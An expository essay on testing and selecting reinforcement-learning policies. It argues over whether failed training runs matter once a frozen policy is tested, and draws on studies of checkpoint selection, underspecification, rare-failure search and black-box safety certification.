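A company that puts a learned controller into a product normally trains a network, freezes its weights and ships copies, so users don't receive the training algorithm. The copies work just as well even if nine other training runs failed. On this view, people who argue for predictability mistake a fault in the training process for a fault in the product.

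Failed runs are also easy to recognize. A walker that learned nothing scores about 25 out of 1,000 and a good one about 962, so a developer could tell them apart after watching one episode. Suppose one run in ten fails, independently of the others. The chance that five runs include at least one good one is

1 − 0.1⁵ = 0.99999

Failed training runs take extra computing time but don't reduce safety. At a 10% failure rate, a developer who retrains only after a failure needs 1/(1 − 0.1) runs on average, or about 1.11. Even at the 23% failure rate estimated for the walkers, the average is only 1.30.

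Selection can also change which algorithm is better. In the example with 50 sites, Algorithm A scores 1,000 unless a run fails, while Algorithm B always scores 850. With retraining, A delivers 1,000 every time for 11% more computing, and all 50 sites can use copies of one good policy. A wide spread can even make an algorithm with a lower average the better choice for someone who keeps only the best run. If an algorithm's scores follow a bell curve with an average of 700 and a standard deviation of 100, the best of ten runs will score about 854 on average. For an algorithm with an average of 750 and a standard deviation of 20, the best of ten will score about 781.

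### What the argument assumes

Failed runs are harmless only if training itself does no harm, tests reveal the failure before anyone uses the policy, and the policy stays fixed afterwards. An agent that learns while in use doesn't meet these conditions. Neither does an agent that each site must train on its own equipment, if a bad run can do damage. A policy that a developer trains in a simulator and then freezes meets the first and third conditions, so whether its failed runs are harmless depends on whether tests reveal them before anyone uses the policy.

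A short calculation shows how much. Let f be the share of runs that produce a bad policy and m the share of bad policies that the test misses. If every good policy passes, the share of bad policies among those that pass is

fm / (fm + 1 − f)

If the test catches every bad policy (m = 0), no bad policies pass, whatever the failure rate in training. If it misses some, the share of passing policies that are bad rises with the failure rate. For example, when a test misses a fifth of bad policies, about 2% of the policies that pass are bad if 10% of runs are bad, and about 17% are bad if half the runs are.

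### A policy has to act during the test

The easiest way to test a network is to measure its error on recorded data, without letting the agent act. This takes seconds and puts nothing at risk, but Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026), in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, found that such measurements can miss a collapse completely.

They trained a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action, on 872 episodes in which people landed a simulated spacecraft. To fly the spacecraft, a planner tries 384 sequences of 25 actions inside the model and refines the most promising ones over four rounds. It then takes the first action of the best sequence and plans again.

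In five of eight training runs with identical code and data but different seeds, the planner's landings improved for a while and then collapsed. Meanwhile, the validation loss, the model's error on recorded episodes held out of training, kept improving. In a comparison of five runs, the one with the worst validation loss late in training had by far the best landings. The problem also depended on the task, since no run with the same eight seeds collapsed when the task was to reach a target with a simulated arm.

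The same seed and settings gave opposite results on two graphics cards. On an RTX 3080, the smoothed return peaked at 99.0, and the last ten saved versions of the model averaged −31.9. On an RTX 5090, the peak was 168.0 and the final average was 157.6. Smolyanskiy and Shock could not identify which difference in training caused the collapse. Because changing the machine can change the outcome, a test result applies to the saved weights and not to the seed and settings used to train them.

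The researchers searched the recorded data for a warning sign. They took 27 measurements, summarized each in four ways, and compared the 108 results with how far each run's landings declined and how good they were at the end. None predicted either outcome better than chance after correcting for the number of candidates, and the most promising one failed on 12 new runs. In two earlier versions of the paper, the researchers claimed that a measure of their own could pick good models without test flights. They withdrew that claim after studying more runs.

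A likely reason is that recorded data cover the situations human pilots got into, whereas a collapse develops over hundreds of steps chosen by the planner. The model also underestimated the penalty for a crash, which is 100 points. When it simulated a crash 25 steps ahead, it predicted a loss of only 7 to 10.

These results support testing a policy in action rather than judging it from recorded data. The collapses were visible once the planner flew the spacecraft, with 20 episodes for each saved version, and Smolyanskiy and Shock recommend running a small number of such tests. These are easy to run in a simulator. Without a good one, the developer has to test whether the policy is safe by running it, unproven, on real equipment.

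### Picking the best of several policies

The selected policy's test score is usually too high, because a policy can rank first through luck as well as quality.

Smolyanskiy and Shock measured this effect. They trained a separate policy on experience generated by one of their world models, saved 20 versions during training, and chose the one with the highest average return over 100 episodes. Its average was 217.5 on those episodes but only 189.5 on 100 new ones. It had two disastrous episodes, with returns below −100, in the first set and five in the second. Another saved version had no disasters in the first set and so looked safer, but it wasn't chosen because its average was only 191.3.

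But the safer-looking version might have been lucky too. Suppose 20 policies all have a true failure rate of 2%, and each is tested for 100 episodes. Each has a 13% chance of finishing without a failure (0.98¹⁰⁰), so there is a 94% chance that at least one will. A developer who picks that one has a policy that is no safer than the others but has a misleading test record. The developer can correct for this by testing the chosen policy again on new episodes and reporting only the second result.

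On physical robots, tests are often too short for this. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, the study of robot arms that learn by imitation, reports that the same saved policy scored differently when tested again. Four policies of one type, trained with different seeds on the same 200 demonstrations, succeeded in 1, 3, 4 and 7 of ten trials. The policy with seven successes is the obvious choice, but that score is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 35% to 93%.

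A larger sample doesn't help if the test leaves out the conditions that matter. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. On the usual test, the average accuracy was 75.9% and the standard deviation between classifiers was about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A classifier's score on the usual test was almost no use for predicting its score on the pixelated pictures.

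A training process is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on the usual test but behave differently elsewhere. The data and the training goal do not determine which of these models it returns, so the result depends on arbitrary details such as the random seed. The performance of ten models for detecting eye disease from photographs of the retina varied more on a type of camera not used in training than on the standard test. The test set for that camera was small, but sampling noise alone does not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007).

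These were supervised networks, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents that learn by trial and error. However, *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly warns that training such agents under identical conditions can yield policies with qualitatively different behaviour.

The lesson for selection is to compare policies under the conditions they will face. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) did something like this in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*. They trained robot arms in simulation on jobs such as screwing a leg into a table. Policies from different seeds did not work equally well on a real robot, so the team trained several and kept the one that coped best with random noise in its actions. This is close to what the objection recommends, except that a good score in the ordinary simulator was not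 enough to select a policy.

### Rare disasters behind a good average

Even a policy that faces realistic conditions can have a good average and a serious fault. Flageat, Lim and Cully (2024), in *Beyond Expected Return*, imagine a robot that cooks a superb breakfast on 85% of mornings and burns the eggs on the rest. Another robot cooks a decent breakfast every day. If a superb breakfast scores 100, a decent one 85 and burned eggs 0, both robots average 85.

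Flageat and colleagues therefore propose subtracting a penalty for spread:

score = average return − α × spread

The user chooses α according to how much they dislike variation. The recommended measure of spread is the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the rollouts from their own median, because a few extreme results barely affect it. But in a safety test the extreme results are often the ones that matter. 85% of the unreliable cook's breakfasts score exactly 100, its median, so its median absolute deviation is zero. By this measure it is as consistent as the other robot. The average of the worst results (CVaR) would distinguish the two robots.

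Their experiments do show that training methods can differ in how consistent their finished policies are, as Chan and colleagues had also found. They tested each policy in 256 rollouts. When noise disturbed the actions of a simulated four-legged body, SAC policies had an average return of 6,752 with a median absolute deviation of 119. An evolution strategy learns by randomly altering whole networks and moving towards the alterations that score well. One that also aimed for consistency averaged 4,790 with a deviation of 0.55. On these figures, a user should choose the steadier policy only if reducing the deviation by one point matters more than gaining about 17 points of average return.

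Hundreds of rollouts can miss much rarer failures. In an early demonstration, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018, *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*) trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. After about 300,000 episodes of training, a typical agent fell roughly once in 110,000 episodes. A tester who chose starting poses at random would need more than 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing even one fall, so finding the fault could take more episodes than training the agent.

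Uesato and colleagues searched for falls more efficiently by using earlier versions of the agent, which fell more often and so provided many examples of dangerous starting poses. They trained a network on those examples to predict which poses were risky, then tested the final agent on the riskiest ones. In the median case, this found a fall after 33 episodes instead of 110,000. In a driving simulator, it found a crash after five episodes instead of 1,000.

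Testing a policy more often in dangerous situations overstates its failure rate, but weighting the failures can correct for this. If a pose appears in the test 100 times as often as it normally would, each fall from that pose counts as a hundredth of a fall. With this method, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, compared with 510,000 for random testing.

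They also tried to pick the most reliable of 50 humanoid policies saved at different points in training. Under random testing, 36 of the 50 never fell, so the tester had no basis for choosing among them. The targeted test found the weak ones quickly and led to a policy more than three times as robust. This result supports relying on testing, but the method needs a simulator where the tester can set up any situation, and it assumes that the final agent fails in ways similar to its earlier versions. If the final agent has a new kind of fault, the predictor may select the wrong situations to test.

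### Certifying a finished policy

Researchers have since done much work on adversarial testing. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) reports that buyers still lack a standard way to accept or reject a policy when the seller keeps its code secret. In the paper's black-box procedure, the tester sends the policy a description of the situation and gets back an action.

An episode counts as a failure if the agent does not complete its task or if its total safety cost exceeds a budget. Counting both prevents an agent from looking safe by giving up early, or successful by ignoring the safety rules. The tester runs 10,000 episodes and counts the failures, k. Because k depends partly on luck, the tester then calculates the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with it. This upper bound is the value of p that solves

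P(k or fewer failures in n episodes, if the true rate is p) = δ

where δ is the accepted risk that the true rate is higher than the bound. GS and colleagues set δ at 10% for a whole group of nine test settings, which leaves about 1.1% for each. A policy passes a setting if its upper bound is at most 5%.

The experiment covered 12 policies, one for each combination of four algorithms and three simulated tasks. The algorithms were PPO, TRPO and their "Lagrangian" versions, which add an adjustable penalty for safety costs above a limit. Only two of the 12 passed without any added noise. The table gives five of the results.

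| Policy | Failed the task | Broke the safety budget | Either | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, TRPO | 1.46% | 99.78% | 99.88% | 99.94% | Rejected |
| Ant, TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.81% | 0.00% | 0.81% | 1.04% | Passed |
| Car, TRPO-Lagrangian | 1.64% | 3.00% | 4.60% | 5.10% | Rejected |
| Point robot, PPO | 0.00% | 10.60% | 10.60% | 11.32% | Rejected |
| Point robot, TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.80% | 2.09% | 2.87% | 3.28% | Passed |

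The car policy failed in fewer than 5% of its episodes, but the procedure rejected it because its true failure rate might have been slightly higher. It would have passed with the same observed rate over more episodes. A buyer who checked only whether agents completed their tasks would have accepted the first ant, which exceeded the safety budget almost every time.

The results for the point robot show that a policy can pass a test and still fail under conditions the test didn't cover. Noise in the robot's motors made little difference, but when GS and colleagues added random noise to its sensors, at 5% of each reading's range, the policy that had passed failed in 39% of episodes. The same policy had also passed all nine settings of a disturbance that they call adversarial, so a disturbance with that label may be milder than ordinary sensor noise.

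The safety budget matters as much as the noise. The certificates allow a total cost of 100 per episode, but the Lagrangian agents trained with a limit of 25. For the point robot under the "adversarial" disturbances, lowering the budget from 100 to 25 raised the average upper bound from 3.3% to 47.5%. A certificate is of little use to a buyer who doesn't know which budget the tester used or doesn't agree with it.

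Each certificate also covers only one policy. GS and colleagues trained every policy with seed 0, so we can't tell from their results how often each algorithm would produce a policy that passes. A developer who ships the tested policy doesn't need to know that rate, but one who plans to retrain does, and also has to test each new policy from scratch.

### What a clean test can promise

The chance of seeing no failures, (1 − p)ⁿ, is the same for n independent test episodes as for n training runs. Setting it equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the test cannot rule out with 95% confidence:

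p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. At 90% confidence, the 3 becomes 2.3, so GS and colleagues need only 45 episodes without a failure to certify a failure rate below 5%.

| Test episodes without a failure | Highest failure rate still possible | Failures this would mean in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
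| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

Ten thousand clean episodes are strong evidence that a policy is not a failed run, but much weaker evidence that it will never hurt anyone. If people use the policy 1,000 times a day, it could still fail every three or four days and be consistent with that result. The humanoid that fell once in 110,000 episodes would get through 10,000 without a fall 91% of the time. A threshold of 5% would allow up to 50 failures a day, which may be acceptable for a robot that carries parcels but not for one that lifts patients.

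The bound also assumes that conditions in real use match those in the test. The point robot failed in 2.9% of episodes with clean sensors and 39% with noisy ones. If that noise affected only 6% of episodes in real use, the overall failure rate would exceed 5%. Testing more episodes with clean sensors would narrow the margin of error around 2.9% but would not bring the estimate closer to the failure rate in real use.

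### Where the two sides part

The objection holds for the simulated walkers. Training harms nobody, one episode is enough to identify a failed run, and the developer can freeze a good policy and copy it. An algorithm that fails in a quarter of its runs wastes some computing time, but a user has no reason to give up performance to avoid that.

Both sides should also be able to agree that a dangerous system needs testing even if its algorithm never produces a failed run, because fifty runs could all learn well and still share the same rare fault.

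They disagree when testing is slow or dangerous. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a car company for which one accident would outweigh the benefits of 100 million miles of driving without one. By the 3/n rule, the company would need about 300 million miles without an accident to show with 95% confidence that its cars have fewer than one accident per 100 million miles. Targeted tests in a simulator could cut that number enormously, if the simulator reproduces the situations that cause real accidents.

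Retraining increases the amount of testing needed, because each new policy needs its own test. If a machine got a new policy every week and took one minute per test episode, it would complete only about 10,000 episodes before the next policy was due, even if it did nothing but run tests. That is enough to rule out failure rates above 0.03%.

Predictable training can save money even for a developer who trusts the test completely. Suppose half the policies that look good in a quick check go on to fail a test that takes three weeks. The developer will need two such tests on average to find a policy that passes, or about six weeks. If only one in ten failed, the average would be a little over three weeks. A run with an obviously low score can be discarded almost immediately, but a policy with a hidden fault takes as much testing as a good one. How much predictability matters therefore depends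 on whether someone can detect the failure before it does harm, and at a price the user can afford.
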